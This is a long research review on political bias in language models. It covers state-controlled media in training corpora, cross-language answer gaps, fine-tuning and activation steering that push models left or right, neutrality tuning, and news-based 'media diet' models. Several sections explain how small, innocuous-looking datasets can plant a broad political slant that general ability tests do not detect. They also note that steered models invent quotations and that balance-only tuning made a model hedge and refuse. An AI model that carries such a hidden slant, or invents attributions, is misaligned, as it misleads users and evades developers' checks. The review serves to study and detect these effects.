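The comparison is only a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways. They may be richer, for example, or have more text online in their language. Language is also an imprecise proxy for some countries' media. The study includes South Africa for Afrikaans, a minority language there, and India for Hindi, although India also has a large English-language press. Some of the text behind the English answers about India therefore also comes from Indian media.

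### Newer models

The commercial models in the six studies date from 2024 or earlier, but the researchers have since repeated three of the studies on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same team in Good Authority, reports a new comparison of 38 countries using GPT-5.5. It found the same pattern, with answers in the local language favouring those in power more often where the media were less free. OpenAI has released newer models since, but the result makes it unlikely that the effect was specific to early chatbots.

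The team also repeated the memorisation test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, explains that they had to change the method because some models, notably Gemini, replied with comments in English instead of continuing the Chinese text. The new models could also write longer completions, so any difference in rates between old and new models could come from the change in method.

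### Other explanations

Culture could explain part of the gap between languages. People who write in Chinese may view China more warmly than people who write in English, whether or not the government tells them to. The effect of ordinary web text on Llama is consistent with this. But culture does not easily explain why scripted news had a stronger effect than other news from state-controlled papers, or why the gap tracks press freedom across many countries. Press freedom and public opinion are also hard to separate, because censorship influences what people believe and what they dare to write.

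Some of the effect may be unrelated to warmth towards a government. Waight and colleagues also asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccines, using the main languages of 59 countries. The models most often gave the American schedule. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, they were more likely to give the local answer if most speakers of the language lived there. GPT-4o gave the local answer in an estimated 8 per cent of cases for a language with 60 per cent of its speakers in the country, and in almost 17 per cent for a language with 98 per cent. National attitudes can't explain the age a model gives for a vaccine, so this supports the idea that official text in a language affects answers in that language. The models' preference for the American schedule also shows how strongly American text affects answers in other languages.

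Post-training is harder to rule out. Developers may tune their models mostly in English, so a habit of mentioning human rights abuses or rigged elections could be stronger in English than in Chinese. Tuning would then explain part of the gap between the English and Chinese answers. The researchers reply that some kinds of safety training carry over between languages, but not every political habit necessarily does. They also found that Chinese instructions weakened the effect on Llama, which suggests that the language used for tuning matters.

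Bladon and Bent found with Qwen 2.5 that tuning can also create a pro-government slant by itself. That could explain the behaviour of some Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to train their models to praise the Chinese government only in Chinese.

State-controlled media are therefore a likely cause of the differences between languages, but probably not the only one. There is strong evidence that the training data contain state-coordinated text and that such text can shift what a small model says. It is unknown how much of the gap in commercial models this text explains, because nobody outside the companies can retrain the models without it.

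### State media in 114 languages

The China studies track copied wording across the web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, instead counted pages from state media websites. They collected 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public training corpora. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they used ratings from the State Media Monitor database to separate these from government-controlled outlets.

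Controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The share jumped in 2016 because the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. Another jump began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell sharply, probably because publishers had opted out of having their pages collected.

The rise is smaller as a share of the whole corpus. All state media made up 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all pages. The main change is that independent public broadcasters have largely disappeared from the newest English data.

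The choice of ratings also affects the result. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. Those ratings class the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled, whereas the 2024 ratings classed them as independent. With ratings from 2022, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages.

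| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A high share of state media pages does not always mean the local government has a strong influence. Norway's state media pages come from an independent broadcaster. The Uyghur-language outlets classed as controlled may include Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds and which has been very critical of Beijing. Training on media from both governments could pull a model in opposite directions.

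State media's own websites supplied 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues found a higher figure, 1.64 per cent, in a different corpus, CulturaX. The two figures are compatible because Waight and colleagues counted official wording on any site, and most of it was not on the outlets' own websites.

### State media as a source for answers

State media can also affect a model that was not trained on them, if a search returns their articles. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about territorial disputes. When the system retrieved articles from one country's state media, the model's answers moved towards that country's claims. On Crimea, for instance, Russian state media stress who controls the territory, while Ukrainian outlets stress the internationally recognised border.

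The shift was strongest with articles in English, which state media write for foreign readers, but in the Llama experiment scripted news had its strongest effect in Chinese. The difference makes sense because a model that retrieves an article can use its text directly and does not need to have learned anything in that language. Articles for foreign readers may also argue a country's case more explicitly than domestic ones, whose readers have heard it many times. Governments could therefore reach English-speaking users without getting their articles into the training data, which may be one purpose of the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites.

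### What it would cost to remove state media

A developer could leave the websites of state-controlled outlets out of the training data. This would remove little text in major languages, but based on the figures from Li and colleagues, it would remove about 10 per cent of the Uyghur pages, 7 per cent of the Serbian pages in Latin script and 6 per cent of the Khmer pages. Good text is already scarce in many small languages, so a model might become less biased but also less fluent and less informed about the country.

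Blocking government and news sites would miss most of the official wording in Chinese, because 88 per cent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from sites that the researchers could not identify as either. A filter for copied passages would catch more, but it would also remove up to 24 per cent of the documents on some political topics, including harmless ones such as reports of interest-rate decisions.

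Developers could also make a model's answers agree across languages, either by translating every question into English first or by tuning the model. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the difference without removing the influence of powerful institutions. It could also spread the slant of English-language sources to people who use other languages, much as the models already give American vaccine schedules to parents in other countries.

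## Experiments that move a model left or right by fine-tuning

The Llama experiment on Chinese state news first trained a model on raw articles and then taught it to answer questions. Most researchers who try to shift a model's politics instead fine-tune a finished chat model on questions paired with prewritten answers. This takes little text and can change the model's answers on subjects the fine-tuning data doesn't cover.

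### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a question with one answer. The training program calculates how likely the model was to produce each successive word of that answer, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those words more likely. The model learns the answer's position, tone and format together, because the program measures only how likely the words are.

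LoRA adds a correction to selected matrices, the tables in which the weights are arranged:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

W is the original matrix, and W′ is the one the tuned model uses. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as W. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α sets the strength of the correction. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many, and training changes only those.

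Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning, trains a model on questions that each have a preferred answer and a rejected one. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) built such pairs to make models more right-wing. One question is about the impact of President Biden's policies on the American economy and society. The preferred answer describes devastating consequences for millions of Americans, and the rejected one describes improvements in their lives. Swapping the two labels would train the model in the opposite direction.

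The DPO formula, as given in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), starts with a score for each answer:

s(answer) = β × log [p(answer) / p_ref(answer)]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and p_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The score is zero if training has not changed the answer's probability, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen. The loss, which training tries to reduce, compares the two scores:

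Loss = −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the program averages the loss over all pairs. At the start, both scores are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected answer one-twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the value in *PoliTune*, the scores are then 0.3 and −0.3, and the loss falls to 0.44. A larger β reaches the same loss with a smaller change in the probabilities, so it keeps the model closer to the original.

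### LeftWingGPT, RightWingGPT and PoliTune

Rozado fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 on supervised examples. LeftWingGPT learned from left-leaning magazines such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and from books by writers such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz. RightWingGPT learned from National Review, The American Conservative and writers such as the philosopher Roger Scruton. DepolarizingGPT, which was meant to combine both sides' views, learned from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and a book by one of its writers. The training data for all three also included answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from the intended viewpoint.

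| Model | Pieces of text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

On political questionnaires, the first two models moved in the intended directions and DepolarizingGPT landed nearer the centre. The experiment does not show whether the magazines or the invented answers caused most of these shifts.

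A changed questionnaire score is weak evidence by itself. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often shifted models' scores significantly, whatever the training text was about. With Mistral, this happened on every task, including the control tasks. Rozado's result is more convincing because two similar training runs moved the same model in opposite directions, which a general side effect of fine-tuning would not explain.

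Agiza and colleagues worked with two smaller open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on a single graphics processor. They collected right-leaning posts from the social network Truth Social and left-leaning posts from Reddit. They used a larger Llama model to remove posts that were off-topic or had the wrong political leaning, then to write a question to fit each remaining post. This gave 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. They also used the larger model to write the paired answers for DPO, with 2,800 pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left.

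Training the model on the posts without questions worked poorly. With questions added, both models moved towards the intended side on the Political Compass and in GPT-4's ratings of their answers, which ran from 0 (left) to 20 (right). GPT-4 rated answers to only five prompts, and the published list contains one of them twice.

Training on social media posts also made the models write worse. When asked about inflation and unemployment, the model trained on posts wrote two short sentences without capital letters, while the DPO version wrote a structured argument. A Mistral model that was supposed to lean left called itself a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it".

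These experiments also change a model's willingness to answer at all. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, put 105 political statements to GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, and to left-wing and right-wing versions of each. Another model classified each free-text reply by its degree of agreement or as a refusal to take a position.

| Model | Untuned: no position | Left version: no position | Right version: no position |
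|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

The untuned GPT-3.5 hardly ever took a side in this test. A forced-choice questionnaire doesn't show that fine-tuning made the model take sides more often, because it records a position for the untuned model too.

### Models that answer for Swiss parties

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to answer for whichever Swiss party the prompt named, rather than for the left or right in general. They collected about 100,000 short comments in which candidates for the national parliament explained their answers to the Smartvote questionnaire, covering some 200 questions from three elections.

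For each example, the preferred answer was a comment by a candidate of the named party. The rejected answer was a comment on the same question, in the same language, from a candidate of another party. DPO gave unsatisfactory results in early trials, so the team used a related method called ORPO:

Loss = L_SFT + λ × L_OR

L_SFT is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred comment. L_OR compares the odds, p / (1 − p), of the two comments and falls as the preferred comment's odds rise relative to the rejected one's. λ sets the weight of L_OR. ORPO does not require a frozen copy of the model.

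When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT answered yes in nearly the same way for the Social Democrats, the centre-right FDP and the right-wing SVP. The tuned model replied for the FDP that schools are the cantons' responsibility, and for the SVP that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution. Across all questions, the tuned model's answers for different parties shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's did.

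Its text was also closest to the candidates' own. It scored 0.64 on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.49 for ChatGPT with a few examples in the prompt, 0.24 for ChatGPT without any, and 0.38 for Llama with supervised tuning alone. But the score also depends on how well the text matches in length and tone, so it cannot show how often the model got a party's position right. Human judges preferred the tuned model about 60 per cent of the time. It won more often than it lost when they chose on accuracy, but lost slightly more often than it won when they chose on nuance.

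When two parties agree on a question, as they often do, this choice of rejected comments trains the model to prefer one comment over another that takes the same position. This may teach the model more about each party's wording than its positions. Even so, every party comment answers a named question and has a known author, unlike most partisan text.

### Economics lessons that changed answers about crime

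Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested how fine-tuning affects GPT-4.1 on subjects that the training data leaves out. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had a Claude model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. On the best way to raise tax revenue, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption and the left-leaning one favours taxing capital income and wealth, both of which are positions that economists defend.

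The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked all the copies about other subjects. An LLM judge rated the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The ideological shift is the average rating after training minus the average before it, so a negative number means a move to the right. The team defines breadth as the range of subjects on which that shift differs reliably from zero.

| Subject of the questions | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
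|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of ten subjects | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Control questions, such as on jigsaw puzzles | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The right-leaning and left-leaning copies moved in opposite directions on all ten subjects. They also moved on everyday matters such as shopping and work. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation. They suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give the economics answers, then answers other questions as that person would. They have not tested that explanation directly.

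Some of the effect may come from a link between the words for directions and the words for politics, rather than from an inferred person. On questions such as which way to turn at a fork in the road, the copies trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" more often than before, and the left-trained copies chose them less often. Neither changed its preference between east and west.

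Other training sets had similar effects. Training on 62 practical questions about business finance shifted the model about three-quarters as far as the academic set did. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written from a diversity and inclusion perspective, moved the model left almost as far as the left-leaning economics set did. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, a model trained only to prefer country music to hip-hop and pop agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

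Because a model wrote most of these examples, the team also fine-tuned on published explanations from think tanks, 147 from the right and 92 from the left. The average rating moved by −0.07 with the right-leaning texts and +0.11 with the left-leaning ones, which shows that the effect does not depend on machine-written text. These results are weaker evidence that the effect extends beyond the training subjects, because the texts were openly political and some covered subjects in the test.

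### Fine-tuning compared with examples in a prompt

Developers can also steer a model without changing its weights by putting examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues gave the untuned GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic. They define amplification as the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from prompting.

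On economics questions outside the training set, right-leaning training moved the answers by −0.26 and right-leaning prompts moved them almost as far, by −0.21, so training amplified the shift by only 0.05. On other subjects, right-leaning prompts shifted the answers very little, by between −0.08 and +0.07, although training on the same material moved the model far to the right. Left-leaning prompts had most of the effect of left-leaning training.

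GPT-4.1 leaned left before the experiment, which may explain why a few examples were enough to push it further left. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, because the prompts had five examples while the training set had 200. Some of the amplification could disappear with longer prompts.

The largest differences appeared on questions designed to draw out extreme views. For example, the right-trained copy attributed racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination, and the left-trained copy argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or the threat of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average extremity of answers to far-right prompts rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after both right-leaning and balanced training, so the right-leaning content cannot account for the increase. It may come from the academic tone or from weakened safety training.

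### Checks on the result

Three judges from other model families rated the same answers, and their results closely followed the original judge's. The judges differed on the size of the shifts, though. GPT-4o's ratings showed a larger shift from left-leaning training than from right-leaning training, and Claude Sonnet 5's showed the reverse.

Graham and colleagues also used tests that need no judge. In one, the model chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to 159 questions. The original version always listed the right-leaning answer first, and right-leaning training had made the model more likely to pick whichever answer came first. Using both orders reduced the measured shift by more than a quarter. The next table gives the corrected results along with Political Compass scores, where negative numbers mean left or libertarian.

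| Version of GPT-4.1 | Left-leaning choices | Compass, economic | Compass, social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 70% | −8.4 | −8.1 |
| Right-leaning economics | 42% | −4.0 | −6.6 |
| Balanced economics | 59% | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| Left-leaning economics | 86% | −10.0 | −9.5 |

On the Political Compass, balanced training moved the model slightly further from the left than right-leaning training did. Comparing the right-leaning model only with the untuned one would therefore wrongly attribute the whole change to right-wing content. The paired choices and the judge's ratings do distinguish the right-leaning model from the balanced one, so the finding still holds, but the balanced model is a fairer baseline than the untuned one.

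The replication on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, was weaker. Left-leaning economics moved it by +0.09 and right-leaning economics by −0.04. Balanced economics moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning set. These ratings support the claim for left-leaning training but not for right-leaning training. The paired choices show a larger effect from the right-leaning set, but the study reports no check on answer order for Gemma.

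The fine-tuning barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model solved 94.6 per cent of the problems before training, 94.1 per cent after training on right-leaning economics and 94.5 per cent after training on left-leaning economics. A developer who checked only general ability would miss the political shift. The only model in the study that lost much accuracy was one trained on false claims about food safety.

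If a model tuned to match one outlet fills in the subjects missing from its training with the usual views of one political side, it will miss the outlet's exceptions, such as a left-leaning paper's opposition to fuel subsidies. Training on whole news archives covers more subjects, so the model has fewer to fill in.

### A partisan direction inside Llama

One reason for such wide effects could be that a model represents many political subjects in a shared way. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for evidence of this inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model processes text in 32 layers, each producing a list of 4,096 numbers called activations. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model. For each layer, Tam then trained a simple classifier to tell Republican from Democratic tweets using only that layer's activations.

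The classifier's weights define a direction, and a tweet's position along it is its partisan score. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet would score higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.945). On tweets held back from training, the AUC was 0.935. When asked directly for the author's party, the same model was right only 64 per cent of the time, partly because many tweets have no political content.

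A classifier can find a pattern that the model never uses, so Tam then changed the activations while the model was writing. Shifting them left made the model complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer system, and shifting them right made it call the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". Answers to some questions with no obvious politics also changed. When asked for good places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland after a shift to the left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a shift to the right. Advice on cars and home energy stayed much the same.

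The method was unreliable in two ways. When pushed to either side, the model invented quotations and attributed them to real people on that side, such as a Republican congressman's estimate of a tax increase. Some pushes also failed to produce the expected view. For example, the model still listed objections to repealing Obamacare after a push to the right. Tam tested 150 prompts and gives examples of the results, but does not count how many responses shifted as intended.

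Only the activations changed between the answers, so the experiment shows a causal link where there had been only a correlation. It also shows that a model's political slant can shift without new training text. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result in several languages from changing the output of selected attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to each other.

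Research on fine-tuning suggests the same thing. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) tuned four models on six political topics, one topic at a time, and found some units that responded to politics in general and others tied to a single topic. Changes to the general units could spread a new stance from one topic to another. Nobody has yet shown that the economics training worked by moving GPT-4.1 along a direction like Tam's.

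An outlet's editorial stance may not lie along such a direction. Tam's classifier learned from the tweets of two American parties, so moving along its direction makes text more Republican or more Democratic. There is no obvious way to use it to make text oppose a fuel subsidy from the left.

### How little text is enough, and what limits the effect

Rozado used about 7 million tokens for each partisan model. The economics sets had 200 answers of around 150 words, about 30,000 words in all, and some of the other sets had only 50 answers. These experiments used different models and tests, so they do not establish the minimum amount of data needed, but they show that fine-tuning can shift a model's politics without a large archive of text.

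A second study by Tam (2026), *The Neutral Mask*, suggests why. It compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the finished chat version on 84 prompts. The base model often continued a sentence in a partisan voice, and completed one about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as though the Foundation had written it. The chat model described the Foundation from outside. The chat model's partisan scores spanned less than a quarter of the base model's range, yet the partisan direction was still present and could still be used to steer the model. If tuning for neutrality mostly disconnects political patterns from the output, a little further tuning may be enough to reconnect them.

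One weakness of that account is that Tam found the direction in the chat model and applied it to the base model, whose activations may be organised differently. The base model's scores are therefore not a reliable measure of how partisan it was.

Several things reduced the shift in Graham and colleagues' experiments:

- **Other training text.** Mixing in an equal number of everyday and coding questions cut the average effect of left-leaning economics from +0.20 to +0.10, and that of right-leaning economics from −0.20 to −0.02.
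- **The model's starting point.** The team suggests that right-leaning training lost more in the mix because it was working against GPT-4.1's existing lean.
- **Tone.** Rewriting the answers in a chatty style weakened the judge's ratings of the shift. The right-leaning version nevertheless crossed to the economic right on the Political Compass, at +1.4.
- **The size of the update.** On Gemma, a lower LoRA rank or fewer passes through the data gave smaller shifts.

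The format of the text matters too, as *PoliTune* found when posts without questions had little effect.

### Tuning towards neutrality

A developer who wants a right-wing model can reward right-wing answers. Neutrality is harder to reward because a model can look neutral by saying nothing useful. Phan and colleagues therefore trained with two rewards, one for answers that were balanced in tone and framing and one for answers that did what the user asked. They calculated the first reward by multiplying a balance score by a helpfulness score, so an empty answer received none of it, however balanced it was.

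These experiments used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with roughly 500 prompts for each goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers during training and GPT-5.5 scored the final test, which reduces the risk that the model had only learned to produce answers that Gemini scores highly.

| Model | Consistent tone and framing | Consistent helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 20.9% | 51.6% |
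| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The tuned model beat every leading model in the comparison on both measures. A model trained only for balance hedged and refused, while one trained only for helpfulness argued for whatever position it was prompted to take. The test used the same list of manipulation techniques as the training, which probably inflated the tuned model's scores. The tuned model also improved on a separate test of how it values the lives of people from different groups. But a score of 61.5 per cent means the judge still found uneven treatment in many pairs.

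Simpler attempts at neutrality have had mixed results. Tam removed the partisan direction from the model's activations. The model then gave a plain description of Senator Bernie Sanders, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative attack on the policy. Training GPT-4.1 on the balanced economics answers moved it to the right, closer to the middle of the judge's scale, but also made its answers to extreme prompts more extreme. DepolarizingGPT scored near the centre because it had learned one think tank's idea of a moderate position, which people on either side could reasonably call a slant.

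Tuning can therefore make a model more even-handed, but a partisan slant is easier to specify and takes less tuning. Neutrality may also be less durable. In the test by Wachter and colleagues, GPT-3.5 usually declined to take a position, but it almost stopped declining after partisan fine-tuning in either direction.

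## Experiments that tune a model to particular news sources

Matching one newspaper or broadcaster is a narrower goal than moving a model left or right. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) came close to it in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They trained separate "media diet models" on news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and NPR, the US public radio network. However, they aimed to predict the opinions of each outlet's audience, which can differ from the outlet's own stance.

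### How a media diet model works

The team started with BERT, an early Google model that predicts words missing from a sentence. BERT had learned from Wikipedia and books rather than news websites, so changes in its predictions were easier to trace to the news it was later trained on. For each outlet, the team collected a week of online articles about the coronavirus, 384 on average, and trained BERT to fill in missing words in them. As with LoRA, the training changed only a small set of numbers added to the model. The team also trained models on transcripts from CNN and Fox television and NPR radio.

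They then rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap. One question asked whether closing most businesses was necessary or unnecessary, so the model had to complete a sentence saying that closing them was "___ in order to address the coronavirus outbreak". The original BERT gave the word "necessary" a probability of 18.8 per cent. The media diet score compares the two models:

Score = probability of the word in the adapted model / probability of the word in the original BERT

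If training on an outlet raised the probability of "necessary" to 28.2 per cent, for instance, the score would be 1.5. Because the score is divided by BERT's own probability, it mainly reflects the effect of training on the news. The team also added the probabilities of synonyms, such as "required" and "compulsory", to count different wordings of the same view.

The real answers came from Pew Research Center surveys of US adults in spring 2020, which also asked people for their main source of news. The team trained each model on articles published the week before the survey it was used to predict. There were 32 questions with two answers each, and four audiences, so the team had 256 scores to compare with the share of each audience that gave each answer.

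The media diet models reached a correlation of 0.46. The original BERT reached 0.27 without any news, and a much simpler model that counts short word sequences reached 0.24 with the news. Leaving out the synonyms cut the media diet models' result to 0.19. The news therefore helped, but the predictions were rough. The score alone explained 27 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and the predicted shares were typically off by more than 20 percentage points.

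### Whose opinions the models predict best

The predictions were better for audiences in which more people followed coronavirus news very closely. They also seemed better when the training text matched the way people got their news. Predictions from the model trained on New York Times web articles had a correlation of 0.54 with the answers of the paper's readers, 59 per cent of whom got their news mainly online. The correlation was 0.38 for Fox News web articles, and only 22 per cent of that audience got their news mainly online. The margins of error overlap widely, so the difference between the two outlets could be due to chance.

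A second test used the University of Michigan's monthly survey of consumer confidence, with 22 questions repeated over 24 months. The overall correlation was only 0.10, but it varied with the type of question.

| Subject of the question | The past | The future |
|---|---|---|
| The country or its economy | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The respondent's own situation | −0.27 | 0.13 |

The paper prints the figure for people's own past as positive, but its margin of error runs from −0.38 to −0.14, so a minus sign is probably missing. The news is understandably a poor guide to whether someone's own finances have improved. The Michigan survey also did not cover news habits, so Chu and colleagues inferred them from age, gender, region and education, which probably weakened all four correlations.

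These results do not show that the models learned how the outlets differ. The paper reports how well each model predicts its own outlet's audience, but not how well the Fox model would predict readers of the New York Times. If it did nearly as well, most of the correlation would come from the week's events, which every outlet covered. One example does point to a difference between outlets. Compared with the CNN model, the Fox model predicted that more people would call the virus a minor threat, and when the team searched the training articles for sentences similar to that claim, more from Fox than from CNN agreed with it.

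The study also cannot separate an outlet's influence from its appeal. People tend to choose news that fits their existing beliefs, so a model could predict Fox viewers' opinions even if Fox had never changed anyone's mind. Chu and colleagues state that they did not measure cause and effect.

### News pooled by political side

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and GPT-2 (an early text generator from OpenAI), on six collections of text. Three contained news from outlets that AllSides rates as left, centre or right. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums on Reddit.

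Both models took the Political Compass test before and after training. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and a program compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "oppose". GPT-2 wrote free replies, which a classifier sorted into agreement or disagreement.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. RoBERTa's average changes, on the test's scale from −10 to +10, were as follows:

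| Training text | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Reddit posts | 0.61 | 1.60 |

Training on left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest single shift, moving RoBERTa from +2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Training on more text or for longer did not push the model towards the extremes. This fits the *PoliTune* experiments, in which social media posts had little effect until the researchers added questions to them. Training on an archive of raw articles may therefore do little to change a model's stated opinions, even if it changes how the model writes.

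The training also affected tasks other than the questionnaire. Feng and colleagues trained each RoBERTa model on the same examples to detect hate speech and false claims. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 per cent on hate speech against Black people and 87.8 per cent on hate speech against Christians, while the version trained on right-leaning news scored 88.8 and 89.6 per cent. Models also flagged a larger share of false claims from outlets with the opposite slant than from outlets that shared their own. The differences are small, but a newspaper that used such a model to moderate readers' comments could treat groups unequally, even if nobody asked the model for an opinion.

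The date of the training text also affects a model's slant. When the team split the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. The shift did not always match the leaning of the text. RoBERTa was further left on economics after training on right-leaning Reddit posts from the later period than after training on earlier ones. A newspaper's archive may contain different editorial lines from different years, so a model trained on all of it could end up with a mix of positions that the paper never held at any one time.

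Because each news collection combined many outlets, the study can show only whether a model picked up a political leaning. Feng and colleagues also point out that a position on two axes hides whether someone is liberal on one issue and conservative on another. An outlet's editorial line consists largely of such combinations.

### Models of partisan communities

Researchers have also tuned models to political communities, using their posts instead of journalism. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.8 million tweets by Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans. They classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

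The test used 30 people and groups from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters. Each model completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then checked whether the model with the more positive completions belonged to the party whose voters had rated that person or group higher. With the best prompt wording, it did 97.3 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs.

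That figure is only about one item in 30 better than the results of two methods that involved no tuning. Searching the tweets for each surname or group and averaging the sentiment of the results got 28 of the 30 items right, or 93.3 per cent. GPT-3, a larger model with no extra training, did equally well with its best prompt when told to speak as a Democrat or a Republican. Always guessing "Democrats" would be right 70 per cent of the time, because Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items. Other wordings of the prompt reduced the tuned models' accuracy to as little as 84.7 per cent.

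The models had also memorised much of their training text. With the best prompt, 65 per cent of the Republican model's tweets and 70 per cent of the Democratic model's were already in the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest reducing this with less training and a different way of choosing words. Copying does no harm when the goal is to summarise what a community has said, but it would be a serious problem when testing whether a model can apply an outlet's views to a new issue.

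A later study, *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023), used the same tweets to train one model for both sides. The researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with instructions to write a liberal or conservative perspective. For the 9 per cent of tweets that mentioned a recognised name, such as Trump or China, the instruction also included that name. The model then wrote 1,000 responses per side on Covid policies, abortion and other disputes. The researchers compared these responses with real tweets on stance, emotion and moral language, such as appeals to fairness or loyalty.

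Tuning brought the model's moral language closer to that of real tweets for both sides on all 11 topics for which the paper gives results. It also brought the emotions closer on all five abortion topics. Stance improved much less. One score measured whether the model reproduced which side was more often for, neutral or against. Of the 11 topics about abortion rights and debates in Congress, tuning improved that score on one, left it unchanged on seven and lowered it on three.

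The paper's stance scores for Covid, which look better, cannot be right as printed. With three classes, a topic can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, but the published figures include 80 and 90. These figures nearly match the Covid scores for moral language, so the wrong numbers may have been put in the table. The remaining results suggest that a model can learn how a political side sounds without getting better at predicting what that side supports, a risk that also applies to tuning a model to a newspaper.

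### Rewriting news for engagement and slant

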